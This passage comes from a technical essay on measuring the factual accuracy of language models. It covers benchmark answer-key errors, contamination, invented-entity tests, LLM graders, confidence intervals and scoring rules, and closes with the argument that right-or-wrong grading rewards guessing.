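The true figure may be higher, since three trainers who read the same mistaken page will agree with each other. Haas and colleagues removed 145 (12%) of their remaining 1,218 questions when they checked for ambiguity and conflicting sources. That isn't a direct estimate of SimpleQA's error rate, because they had already selected for difficulty and were applying a stricter standard.

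Errors in the answer key limit how high a model can score. If 3% of the reference answers are wrong, a model that knows every answer will score about 97%. This hardly matters when comparing models that score 30% and 50%, but it matters a lot near the top. It also matters for a cautious model that is marked wrong on only 4% of the questions, because most of those "errors" could be faults in the answer key. Overly exact reference answers have a similar effect. Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score rose by 1.9 points on the same questions when Haas and colleagues started accepting a range for numeric answers. They now accept any value from 33.7586 to 33.8022 for the longitude of Lilongwe, for example.

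A good way to find wrong reference answers is to look for questions on which strong models from several companies agree with each other but not with the answer key. People then have to check the sources. For FACTS Parametric, three annotators checked each question and answer against the web, and a new annotator reviewed any correction they proposed. Automatically written answers can be about as accurate as SimpleQA's. Bang and colleagues checked a sample of the reference answers that a language model had written for HalluLens and found that 97.2% were correct.

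### Facts on which sources disagree

Most makers of question sets throw out a question when reliable sources disagree about the answer. In August 2026, Pan, Lu and colleagues published ElephantBench, a set made entirely of such questions, in *Blind Men and the Elephant*. The set tests whether models have learned that there is more than one account.

The search for questions started with web pages that a standard quality filter would exclude from training data, because models were expected to have seen the facts on them less often. A language model searched for pairs of pages that contradicted each other. From 4,127 such conflicts, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 8,254 candidate questions. Half named their subject, and the rest described it through clues. An AI agent then searched the web for independent support for each of the conflicting accounts, and human reviewers made the final check, which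 left 1,094 questions. The model being tested is instructed to give every value it recalls if reputable sources differ.

The best of 32 models, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, gave both accounts on 52.4% of the questions and only one on another 45.3%, so it would have scored almost 98% on a test that accepted either answer. The results also suggest that obscure pages are a poor source of obscure facts, since many of the examples are about famous people and events, such as Marilyn Monroe's death and the 1918 influenza pandemic.

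ElephantBench calls an account "verified" if independent sources report it, so a verified account can be false. One question asks for Mother Teresa's date of birth and expects both August 26 and August 27, 1910. She was born on the 26th and baptized on the 27th. Another asks when the game *Kingdom Hearts Re:coded* came out in Europe. One source gives January 14, 2011, specifically for Europe, while the other gives January 11 for "the west". A model that answers only January 14 gets partial credit, though that is arguably the best answer. The score therefore combines awareness of real disputes with memory of other people's mistakes. The set is also smaller than it looks, because its 1,094 questions come from only 402 underlying conflicts.

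ElephantBench is most useful for testing whether a model tells users that sources differ, and less suited to measuring how often the model is wrong.

### Public and private questions

All of SimpleQA is public, which allowed Haas and colleagues to find the faults in it. But copies of the questions and answers are on Hugging Face, a website for sharing datasets, and developers may collect them along with other training text.

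When a knowledge test leaks into a model's training data, the questions stop being a representative sample of what the model knows. A model trained on SimpleQA's answers does know those facts, but if it gets 60% of the questions right because it has seen the test, one cannot infer that it knows about 60% of similar facts.

A leak may make a score higher than expected from the model's size or its results on other closed-book tests. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that runs the test independently, says on its *SimpleQA Verified* page that it suspects Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Instruct was contaminated on that set. Repeating the answer key's mistakes is another warning sign, although the model may have learned them from the same web pages as the people who wrote the key.

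Keeping some questions private allows a more direct check for leaks. Cheng and colleagues published 1,052 of the FACTS Parametric questions and kept another 1,052 private. Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions, runs the models on both sets. Artificial Analysis published only 10% of AA-Omniscience, or 600 questions, choosing them so that models scored about the same on the public part as on the whole set. If a later model does much better on the public part, a leak is a likely explanation. The gap has to be fairly large, though, because for a model that gets 40% right, chance alone could easily produce a four-point difference between 600 public questions and 5,400 private ones.

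When questions are kept private, outsiders can't check the reference answers, and a developer that wants to run the test itself can use only the public part. Private questions also aren't completely secret, because testing a commercial model usually means sending them to its developer's servers.

In the short-answer part of HalluLens, by Bang and colleagues, a language model writes 5,000 new questions from Wikipedia for each run, so there is no fixed list to leak. The scores were stable, with an average standard deviation of about one percentage point over three runs. But two evaluators who test different models will use different questions, and nobody will have checked every new reference answer by hand.

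### Invented entities

New questions about things that don't exist are even easier to generate, and they need no reference answers. When asked about *Penapis lusitanica*, an animal that Bang and colleagues made up, a model is right only if it abstains or says that the animal doesn't seem to exist. These questions test whether a model recognises that it knows nothing about a subject, but they don't measure how many facts it knows.

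HalluLens includes two kinds of invented names. For the first, Bang and colleagues swapped words between the names of real species or medicines and checked the results against databases of real names. For the second, they had three language models make up businesses, events and products, and a web search found none of them. GPT-4o treated 65.9% of the first kind as real but only 18.7% of the second. Results from two sets of invented names are therefore hard to compare unless both sets were made in the same way.

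Jung and Gonen (2026) did this on a much larger scale in *PhantomBench*, with 62,411 invented terms and names. They made "entermolecule chemistry" by replacing "nuclear" in "nuclear chemistry" with a blend of "enteric" and "macromolecule", and "Battle for Wagner" by combining parts of real names. They kept only phrases with no exact match in Dolma, a collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, books and papers.

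The form of a question can greatly affect how often a model abstains. When Jung and Gonen asked Gemini 2.5 Pro whether an invented term existed, it failed to abstain 2.8% of the time. When they asked what the term meant, which implies that it exists, the figure was 35.0%. For invented names of events, places and works, however, the two figures were almost the same, at 29.3% and 28.6%. An evaluator should use both forms, since users often assume that the things they ask about exist.

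A model can do well on a test of invented names just by abstaining often. In PhantomBench, the models that abstained most often on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on common, real ones. In HalluLens, Google's Gemma models refused to discuss any medicine, real or not, so their low error rate on invented medicines is not evidence that they recognised the names as fake. The test needs a matching set of real names to show whether a model abstains on those too.

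Jung and Gonen also propose invented concepts as a stand-in for rare ones, which are hard to collect in large numbers. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, abstention rates for invented concepts had a correlation of 0.755 with those for rare concepts and 0.322 with those for common ones. This is reasonable support for using invented concepts to study when models abstain, but it doesn't show that they can predict how often a model's answers about real, rare concepts are correct.

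It is also hard to be sure that something doesn't exist. Dolma's text ends in 2023 and may not mention a small festival or local strike. Some of the invented terms also make sense. "Levamisole dermatitis" can only mean skin inflammation related to the drug levamisole, and a model that gives this definition has made up almost nothing. Jung and Gonen treat guessing a phrase's meaning from its parts as a form of abstention, but a grader could easily mistake such a reply for a claim that the condition exists.

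Even a reply that correctly abstains can contain errors. Jung and Gonen read 64 such replies and found that 23 made specific claims about related concepts. In 11 of those, some of the information was false or made up.

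## Running the test and grading the answers

Two evaluators can put the same questions to the same model and publish different scores. Epoch AI attributes such discrepancies to differences in settings and notes that evaluators often don't report which prompt they used, or which temperature (the setting for how much randomness goes into choosing each word). An evaluator can avoid most of this by fixing the choices in advance and recording them:

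1. Turn off search and every other tool, and send each question in a new conversation.
2. Run a few questions and confirm from the logs that the model made no tool calls and that no other model answered. Check again after the full run.
3. Write the instructions and use them unchanged for every model.
4. Set the thinking effort, the temperature and the limit on output length.
5. Decide how many answers to collect per question.
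6. Grade every answer with the same grader model and the same rules.
7. Have people regrade a sample, then calculate the uncertainty.

Running the test through the API (the interface that developers offer to other software) is safer than using a chat app, which may search the web automatically. The logs should show no tool calls, no citations and no more input text than the evaluator sent. An easy extra check is to add some questions about minor events from the past few weeks. Without tools, every model in *LiveBrowseComp* got less than 2% of such questions right, so a model that does much better is probably looking things up.

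Requests also fail for technical reasons, and a failed request counts as an abstention if the software records it as an empty answer. Artificial Analysis retries a failed request up to 30 times, reviews the remaining failures by hand and withholds results affected by persistent failures, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

### Permission to say "I don't know"

In AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis asks for just the answer. It also tells the model that if it doesn't know or needs more context, "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". The closed-book prompt in *LiveBrowseComp* has the opposite instruction: "When uncertain, make your best educated guess rather than analyzing endlessly."

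Suppose a hypothetical model reliably recalls the answers to 600 of 1,000 questions, and its guesses on the other 400 are right 20% of the time. If the prompt requires a best guess, the model gets 680 right and 320 wrong. If the prompt permits abstention and the model declines to answer 300 of the 400, it gets 620 right and 80 wrong. Requiring an answer raises accuracy by six percentage points and quadruples the errors, although the model's weights are the same. An evaluator can estimate how much a result depends on the instructions by running a few hundred questions under both prompts.

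Smaller details of a prompt may matter too. Artificial Analysis names the topic and category of each question in its prompt, a cue that real users may not give. Its paper describes the prompt as telling models to answer only if they are confident, which is stricter than the actual wording. Anyone repeating a test should copy the prompt itself rather than rely on a description.

### Thinking effort and repeated answers

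Many models generate thinking before they answer, and developers let users choose how much. When Artificial Analysis tested Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, the model produced 11 times as much output at the highest of its five effort settings as at the lowest. Its score on the company's general index, which also covers coding and office work, rose from 58 to 66. Evaluators should therefore publish the effort setting with the score.

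Testers cannot always use the same thinking setting for every model. In its closed-book runs, *LiveBrowseComp* turned thinking off for DeepSeek V4, left it uncontrolled for MiniMax M2.5 and set it to high for Seed 2.0 Pro. GLM-5 and the Kimi models could think until they used up their allowance, and then the software cut them off and made them answer. The paper attributes these differences to the developers' APIs. A gap between DeepSeek V4 and Seed 2.0 Pro in these runs could come from the thinking setting as well as from what the models know.

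If the limit on output length is low, a model may use it all on thinking and never give an answer. Artificial Analysis sets the limit for thinking models to the maximum their developers permit. It sets the temperature to 0.6 for these models and to 0 for the rest, unless the developer recommends a different value.

At any temperature above 0, a second run will give somewhat different answers. *LiveBrowseComp* collected four answers per question and reported both avg@4, the average accuracy of the four, and pass@4, the share of questions with at least one correct answer. Pass@4 overstates the accuracy of a model that guesses. If each attempt at a question has a 25% chance of being right, the expected avg@4 is 25%, but the expected pass@4 is 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68%. Users usually see one answer, so avg@4 is closer to the accuracy they get.

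Artificial Analysis collects one answer per question. It justifies this with ten repeat runs of several models, in which the net score (the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones) had a standard deviation below 0.005, presumably on a scale from −1 to 1. This is good evidence that rerunning the same questions would give almost the same score, but it doesn't show how much the score would change with different questions.

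### Which model answered

An evaluator also has to check that the model named in the results produced the answers. Anthropic screens requests to Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, for sensitive subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered flagged requests in Anthropic's own apps, and the coding app recorded the switch in a separate log event, not in the answer. Through the API, the evaluator received a refusal unless they had chosen to have Opus 4.8 retry the request.

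Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5 with this fallback on and disclosed that Opus 4.8 answered 9% of the AA-Omniscience questions, so the published score combines the results of two models. If Opus 4.8 was 20 points less accurate on those questions than Fable 5 would have been, the published score understates Fable 5's accuracy by 1.8 points. The error could be much larger within a single field, because the screening affects some subjects far more than others.

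Vals AI, another testing company, published scores with the fallback and scores that counted every refusal as a failure. On its overall index, the two scores differed by 0.2 points. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.2% with the fallback and 55.6% when refusals counted as failures.

The blended score is reasonable for a customer who will use the model with the fallback on. To compare the knowledge stored in two models' weights, it is better to drop the flagged questions for both models and report how many there were. Counting refusals as abstentions is the worst option, because it would make a safety filter's refusals look like the model recognizing what it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis still blends the scores, but its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page uses labels such as "Max, Default Fallback", which show the effort setting and that a second model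 may have contributed.

### Grading rules and hard cases

Exact text matching would mark "W. Weghorst" wrong when the reference answer is "Wout Weghorst", so most evaluators use a model to grade replies. The grader model receives the question, the reference answer, the reply, a set of rules and some worked examples, and returns a single grade. SimpleQA's grades are correct, incorrect and not attempted. Artificial Analysis adds a fourth, partially correct, for replies at the wrong level of detail, such as "25" when the reference answer is 24.8. *LiveBrowseComp* uses only yes and no as grades, so an abstention gets the same grade as an invented answer.

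Haas and colleagues looked for weaknesses in OpenAI's grading prompt before using it for SimpleQA Verified. They collected replies from several models, had the grader mark each one ten times at a high temperature, and read the replies whose grades varied most. This method finds unclear rules with little effort, but it misses any mistake the grader makes every time. They found four kinds of reply that were graded inconsistently.

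One difficulty was grading numbers that were close to the reference answer. For example, a model replied that Annie Jump Cannon could classify 180 stars per hour, when the reference answer is 200. OpenAI's rule required a number to be correct to the last significant figure of the reference answer. Haas and colleagues replaced this rule with an accepted range written into each reference answer. Small counts and inherently exact quantities must still match exactly, but most medium-sized numbers get a margin of about 1%, and very large ones about 5%. The reference answer for the number of UN Volunteers in 2019 is 8,282, and a reply of 8,333 failed under the old rule but passes under the new one. Choosing the range still requires judgement. One question asks for the "exact number" of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, and the new key accepts anything from 2,006,000 to 2,217,157.

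Artificial Analysis kept the significant-figure rule, but some of the examples in its prompt don't fit it. In one, 1.75 is marked correct when the reference height is 1.73 metres. In others, "100.2 million" is marked correct against 100 million, but "28.1 million" only partially correct against 28 million. Two grader models may resolve these inconsistencies differently.

Hedged answers were also difficult to grade. Under the revised rules, a reply may mention several candidates if it finally commits to one, and the grader marks that one. "Probably Weghorst, though it could have been van Dijk" should therefore pass, while "Either Weghorst or van Dijk, I'm not sure which" counts as not attempted. Haas and colleagues wanted to keep models from gaining points by listing guesses until one is right.

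When a reply answers the question correctly but adds other details, the grader should, under the revised prompt, judge only the direct answer and ignore anything else that doesn't contradict the reference. A reply that correctly names Weghorst as the scorer still passes if it says he scored in the first half, although he scored late in the second. This makes grading more consistent and avoids penalising models for longer replies, but the test misses false details that would matter in a product that writes whole paragraphs. Artificial Analysis largely avoids this problem by asking models for only the answer.

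Some replies decline to answer without saying "I don't know". Asked for the full name of a Colombian footballer, one model replied that it couldn't find him in the databases it had access to. Haas and colleagues added more examples of such replies so that the grader would consistently mark them as not attempted. A flat denial such as "Barack Obama does not have any children" is instead marked incorrect, because it contradicts the reference answer.

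### Checking the grader against people

On short factual answers, good graders agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026), two people labelled 400 short answers without seeing the grader's marks. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.97 and 0.93 between the grader and each person, and 0.95 between the two people. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) reports agreement of 98% to 100%, depending on the type of question, and *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) reports 92%.

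Abstentions may be harder to grade. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), a person and the grader, GPT-4o mini, agreed on only 84% of judgements about abstention. GPT-4o mini is a small and fairly old model, and the study tested models with search, so a better grader might do well on a closed-book test. Still, an evaluator who wants to report abstentions should audit them separately, because if a model abstains on 5% of questions, a random sample of 200 replies will contain only about ten abstentions.

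Grader errors do the most damage when they mostly go in one direction. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal question answering, compared a grader's marks with people's:

| | People: correct | People: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Grader: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Grader: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

People and the grader agreed on 88.3% of the answers, but the model's accuracy was 72.0% by people's grades and only 62.1% by the grader's, because the grader often failed answers that were right but less specific than the reference. The grader in *ListQA* (2026), which marks each item in a list, agreed with people on 92.8% of items and was also slightly too strict.

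*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends correcting for this with a sample that people have labelled. The sample gives the grader's sensitivity $q_1$, the share of truly correct answers that it passes, and its specificity $q_0$, the share of truly incorrect answers that it fails. If the grader passes a share $p$ of all answers, the estimated true accuracy is

$$\hat\theta=\frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}.$$

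In the legal example, $q_1$ is 61.2/72.0, or 0.85, and $q_0$ is 27.1/28.0, or about 0.97. If the same grader passed 50% of another model's answers, that model's corrected accuracy would be about 57%. The correction assumes the grader makes errors at the same rates on both models, which may not be true if one writes vaguer answers.

The correction adds uncertainty because $q_0$ and $q_1$ are estimates. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) tested several methods on 1,000 random splits of its data. With a badly biased grader, uncorrected 90% intervals never contained the true value, while intervals from the formula above always did but were very wide. With a good grader, it is probably enough to publish the agreement table and leave the score uncorrected.

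Checking a grader against a second model costs less than checking it against people, but it is weaker evidence that the grades are correct. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, graders built on Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 agreed on 98.2% of 4,160 replies, so the choice between them hardly mattered there. Both could still make the same mistakes. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) points out that averaging over graders can't remove an error they share, such as marking a correct answer wrong when the reference omits it.

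Evaluators also sometimes replace their graders. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis changed the grader for AA-Omniscience from Gemini 3 Flash Preview to GPT-5.6 Luna, along with making other changes to its general index. Most models' scores on that index moved by less than a point, but one rose by 2.7 points. The company rightly updated all its published scores, because scores from different graders are not strictly comparable.

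### Sampling error

Even with perfect grading, a score depends on which questions the evaluator happened to choose. If a model gets a share $c$ of $n$ independent questions right, the standard error of that share is $\sqrt{c(1-c)/n}$, and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. For 1,000 questions at 70% correct, this gives

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.7\times0.3}{1000}}\approx0.028,$$

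or plus or minus 2.8 points.

The net score needs a different formula. Each question contributes +1 if the answer is correct, −1 if it is wrong and 0 if the model abstains. With $w$ as the share of wrong answers, the average contribution is $c-w$. The average of the squared contributions is $c+w$, because both +1 and −1 have a square of 1. The variance of one contribution is the second quantity minus the square of the first, and averaging over $n$ questions divides it by $n$:

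$$\mathrm{Var}=\frac{c+w-(c-w)^2}{n}.$$

A model that gets 70% right and 13% wrong on 600 questions, the size of the public part of AA-Omniscience, would have a net score of 57. The variance is (0.83 − 0.3249)/600, or about 0.00084, which gives a standard error of 2.9 points and a 95% interval of plus or minus 5.7 points. The interval for accuracy alone on the same questions is plus or minus 3.7 points, though the net score's range is twice as wide.

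Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends collecting more answers per question as one of several ways to reduce this uncertainty, but the gain is often small. Suppose a model always gets 600 of 1,000 questions right, always gets 200 wrong, and gets the other 200 right half the time. Asking each question once gives an interval of plus or minus 2.8 points, and asking each ten times narrows it to plus or minus 2.5. Adding about 270 questions, each answered once, would narrow the interval as much as those 9,000 extra answers.

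The formulas assume that the questions are independent, but those in ElephantBench are not. If a model always did equally well on every question about the same conflict between sources, the 1,094 questions would provide only as much information as about 402 independent ones, and the intervals should be about 1.65 times as wide. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives a formula that adjusts for such clusters by adding the covariance between questions in the same group. Ignoring complications of this kind can make the intervals too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

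When two models answer the same questions, the comparison between them can be more precise than their separate intervals suggest. Suppose model A gets 70% of 1,000 questions right and model B gets 67%. If the evaluator treats the scores as unrelated, the difference is 3 points, plus or minus 4.1, which could easily be chance. But many questions are easy or hard for both models and add nothing to the difference. Suppose A alone is right on 80 questions and B alone on 50. Each question contributes +1, −1 or 0 to the difference, so the net-score formula applies, with 0.08 in place of $c$ and 0.05 in place of $w$. The interval shrinks to plus or minus 2.2 points, so A's lead is unlikely to be chance.

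For example, Artificial Analysis reported an AA-Omniscience accuracy of 67.2% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 65.4% for Fable 5. On the benchmark's original 6,000 questions, an unpaired comparison gives a difference of 1.8 points, plus or minus 1.7. On 3,000 questions, the size of the current version, the margin would be 2.4 points, too wide to show that Fable 5.1 is more accurate. A paired comparison might show whether it is, but that requires both models' grades on every question. Evaluators should therefore keep those grades and publish them where the questions are public.

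## Scoring correct answers, errors and abstentions

After grading, the evaluator knows what share of the questions each model answered correctly, answered incorrectly and declined to answer. Most published results combine these shares into a single score, and the choice of score can determine which of two models ranks higher.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that on SimpleQA without web access, the small model o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly, and its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly. But o4-mini was wrong on 75% of the questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini on only 26%, because the newer model abstained on about half of them. Both models are long out of date, but abstentions affect the scores of current models in the same way.

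### Six scores from the same answers

Let $c$ be the share of all questions that a model gets right and $w$ the share it gets wrong. The rest are abstentions, plus any answers that the grader marks as partially correct. The common measures, with the results for the two OpenAI models, are:

| Measure | Formula | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | $c$ | 24% | 22% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | $c/(c+w)$ | 24% | 46% |
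| F-score | $2c/(1+c+w)$ | 24 | 30 |
| Error share | $w$ | 75% | 26% |
| Guess rate | $w/(1-c)$ | 99% | 33% |
| Net score | $c-w$ | −51 | −4 |

Accuracy gives no credit for abstentions or wrong answers, so it puts o4-mini slightly ahead. The other five measures put gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead, by very different margins.

Accuracy on attempted questions does not reflect how many questions the model attempted. GPT-4o and gpt-5-thinking-mini both scored 46% on this measure, but GPT-4o attempted 96% of the questions, while gpt-5-thinking-mini attempted 48%, so GPT-4o gave twice as many wrong answers. A model could score 100% by answering one question correctly and abstaining from the rest.

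SimpleQA's F-score is the harmonic mean of the first two measures, a kind of average that stays close to the lower of two numbers. A model therefore can't get a high F-score by answering very few questions. But the F-score still rewards many guesses, because answering one more question raises it whenever the chance of being right is more than half the current F-score. A model with an F-score of 30 gains from any guess with more than a 15% chance of being right, even one that is probably wrong.

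The error share is the easiest measure to interpret because it is how often someone who asked these questions would get a wrong answer. A model that abstains on every question has an error share of zero, so the error share means little without the accuracy.

The guess rate measures how often a model answers wrongly instead of abstaining when it doesn't give the right answer. The rate can rise even when a model learns more and makes no more errors. Suppose a model gets 60 questions right and 20 wrong and abstains on 20, which is a guess rate of 50%. If its developer then teaches it the answers to ten of the questions it abstained on, it gets 70 right and still gets 20 wrong, so its guess rate rises to 67%. The guess rate also doesn't measure how much a model knows. OpenAI's smallest GPT-5 model, gpt-5-thinking-nano, had nearly the same guess rate as gpt-5-thinking-mini (35% against 33%) but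 answered only half as many questions correctly.

The net score gives errors and correct answers equal and opposite weight. This is a judgement about how much harm errors do, and it will be wrong for many uses.

Evaluators should publish the shares of correct answers, errors and abstentions, whichever score they use as the main result. Readers can then calculate all six measures and decide for themselves how heavily to penalize errors.

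### Two meanings of "hallucination rate"

The "hallucination rate" that OpenAI's card gives for SimpleQA is an error share, meaning wrong answers as a percentage of all questions. Artificial Analysis uses the same term in AA-Omniscience for a guess rate, meaning wrong answers as a percentage of the questions the model didn't get right. The two can differ widely for the same answers. OpenAI reported a rate of 40% for gpt-5-thinking, its larger model, which got 55% of the SimpleQA questions right. Under Artificial Analysis's definition, the rate would have been 89%, because the model gave a wrong answer to 40 of every 45 questions it didn't get right.

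A reader who knows the accuracy can convert one into the other:

$$\text{error share}=\text{guess rate}\times(1-\text{accuracy}).$$

This also holds when there are partially correct answers, because Artificial Analysis includes them in the denominator of the guess rate.

Converting guess rates to error rates over all questions can reverse the ranking of two models. A model with 90% accuracy and a 60% guess rate is wrong on 6% of all questions, while one with 40% accuracy and a 20% guess rate is wrong on 12%.

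Elsewhere in the same card, OpenAI uses "hallucination rate" differently, to mean the percentage of factual claims that contain an error in replies to realistic ChatGPT prompts. By that measure, gpt-5-thinking's rate was 65% lower than that of its predecessor, o3. On SimpleQA, the rate fell from 46% to 40%, a reduction of about 13%. The two results come from different tasks, and the first allowed browsing.

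### Calibration

None of the six measures takes account of how confident the model was. To measure calibration, an evaluator asks the model to give a probability with each answer and groups the answers by that probability. A well-calibrated model is right on about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence, about 60% of those it gives with 60% confidence, and so on. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and results:

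$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\lvert k_b-q_b\rvert .$$

Here group $b$ contains $n_b$ of the $n$ answers, $k_b$ is the share of them that are right, and $q_b$ is the average confidence the model stated. Suppose a model gives 200 answers with 90% confidence and gets 150 right, and gives 100 answers with 60% confidence and gets 55 right. The model is overconfident by 15 points in the first group and 5 points in the second, and the weighted average gap is 11.7 points.

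Calibration is separate from knowledge. A model that gives every answer with 10% confidence and gets 10% of them right is perfectly calibrated but almost useless as a source of facts. Calibration is still useful, because a developer can use a calibrated model's confidence to decide when it should abstain.

### Why training produces guesses

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), an influential account of why models guess, argues that the first stage of training makes errors on certain facts unavoidable, and that the usual way of grading models then helps those errors persist. Three of the four researchers were at OpenAI when they wrote it. They published a revised version in Nature in April 2026.

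The first half of the argument is about base models, which have learned to predict text but have not had the training that turns them into assistants. A base model can't work out a birthday it has never seen, for example, because no pattern connects a person's name with their date of birth.

Suppose the training text contains a million statements of birthdays, and 200,000 of them concern people whose birthday it states only once, perhaps in an obituary. If we remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the rest of the text never gives that person's birthday. A new statement from the same source is in nearly the same position, so there is about a 20% chance that it concerns someone whose birthday the training text doesn't give. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate, after I. J. Good and Alan Turing.

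A base model imitates its training text. If people ask it about birthdays in the same proportions as those birthdays appear in the text, about 20% of the questions will concern people whose birthdays it has never seen. Writers who mention a birthday usually state it, so the model learns to give a date instead of saying that it doesn't know. When it has never seen the birthday, that date will be wrong 364 times out of 365.

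Kalai and colleagues proved a version of this for facts that follow no pattern. With at least 99% probability,

$$\text{error rate}\;\ge\; s-\frac{2}{m}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta ,$$

where $s$ is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, $m$ is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to a question (364 for birthdays), $N$ is the number of training examples, and $\delta$ measures how badly calibrated the model is. The paper summarises the result by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, one should expect errors on at least 20% of them. The guaranteed minimum is lower. With a million examples and perfect calibration, the formula gives about 8%, and with 100 million it gives about 18%.

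The errors the proof predicts are on facts the model never saw. The number of facts seen once is used only to estimate how many of those there are, and the proof allows the model to remember every fact it saw once. Real models forget some of these facts too, so their error rates may well be higher.

A more general result covers other kinds of error. Take any base model and use it to sort statements into true and false, by calling a statement true if the model gives it more than a certain probability. Test this on an even mix of true statements and randomly chosen false ones. If the sorting goes wrong on a share $e$ of them, then

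$$\text{error rate}\;\ge\; 2e-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta ,$$

where $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of possible valid and erroneous statements. For facts that the model has no way of learning, the sorting is no better than tossing a coin, so $e$ is close to one half and nearly everything the model generates about them will be wrong. For spelling, which does follow patterns, $e$ is small and so is the minimum error rate.

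Both results depend on $\delta$ being small. Here $\delta$ is the difference between how often the model's own output falls among the statements it gives a high probability and how often real text does. Kalai and colleagues show that if $\delta$ were large, a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would improve its predictions, and ordinary training should already have made that improvement. They also cite OpenAI's finding that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions as a base model and less so after further training.

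### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Base models therefore naturally guess, but later training could remove this fault. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system that answered a fixed list of questions from a database, and said "I don't know" to everything else, would never make anything up. They reject the idea that hallucination is inevitable, so they need another explanation for why assistants still guess.

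"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that models keep guessing when unsure because of the way developers and leaderboards grade them. If a correct answer earns one point and everything else earns nothing, a model with a probability $p$ of being right expects $p$ points from answering and 0 from abstaining, so guessing has the higher expected score even when $p$ is 1%. Of ten widely used benchmarks that the paper reviewed, nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit for abstaining at most.

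The remedy is to penalise errors. Let a correct answer earn 1, an abstention 0 and an error $-L$. The expected score from answering is then $p-L(1-p)$. Answering beats abstaining when

$$p-L(1-p)>0,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>\frac{L}{1+L}.$$

With a penalty of 1, as in the net score, a model should answer only if it is more than 50% confident. A penalty of 3 raises the threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%. In general, a threshold of $t$ requires a penalty of $t/(1-t)$. (The 2025 version of the paper mistakenly gives a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, though its own formula gives 3.)

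The rule can also be used to judge whether a model's guesses raise its expected score. Guesses that are right 20% of the time do so only when the penalty for an error is less than a quarter of the credit for a correct answer.

### Telling the model what an error costs

A model can't adjust its answers to a penalty it hasn't been told about. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (the Nature version), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) propose stating the scoring rule in the question, which they call an open rubric. A model might then decide when to guess, as students can when they know how an exam treats wrong answers.

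They tried this on SimpleQA with four models. First they asked the questions as usual. Then they added a simple check against guessing: the model answered twice, compared its two answers, and abstained if they disagreed. The published accuracies and net scores give the following shares, to within about a point:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
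| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check reduced GPT-5's wrong answers by 30 points and its correct answers by 7. Because it lowered every model's accuracy, a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. Gemini 3 Pro lost the most correct answers for each error avoided, but even for that model the check was worthwhile if the penalty for an error was more than about half the credit for a correct answer.

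Next they put the scoring rule into the prompt. Without the check, stating a penalty of 1 raised GPT-5's net score from 5 to 18 and Grok 4's from 2 to 22. The models adjusted to the penalty, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question.

The open rubric also changed how OpenAI's two small models compared. When the prompt stated the penalty for errors, including in a version that told the models to guess, GPT-5 mini became more accurate than o4-mini. Its lower accuracy in the system card was therefore at least partly due to caution, and using accuracy to measure stored knowledge would have ranked the two models wrongly.

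Kalai and colleagues report that, with an open rubric, the check improved scores at every penalty, including zero. The zero-penalty result is less convincing because they instructed the model never to abstain in that case, and so replaced the check with a different procedure, in which the model chose the better of its two answers. The result shows that a second attempt can improve accuracy, but not that abstaining on inconsistent answers no longer reduces it.

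### Objections to the argument

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, an earlier paper by Kalai and Vempala, introduced the argument about facts seen once, without questions or abstentions. *Innovation* (2026) points out that this earlier framework has no notion of truth apart from the training source. A statement counts as a fact if the source could contain it. A model trained on Wikipedia would therefore be hallucinating whenever it made a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even a true one. A closed-book factuality test compares answers with the world, so this is a serious mismatch. The later papers mostly avoid it because they start from a set of errors, which can be defined as false statements, and assume that the training text contains none. Real training text contains many false statements, which should lead to more errors, so the proven minimum still makes sense as a minimum.

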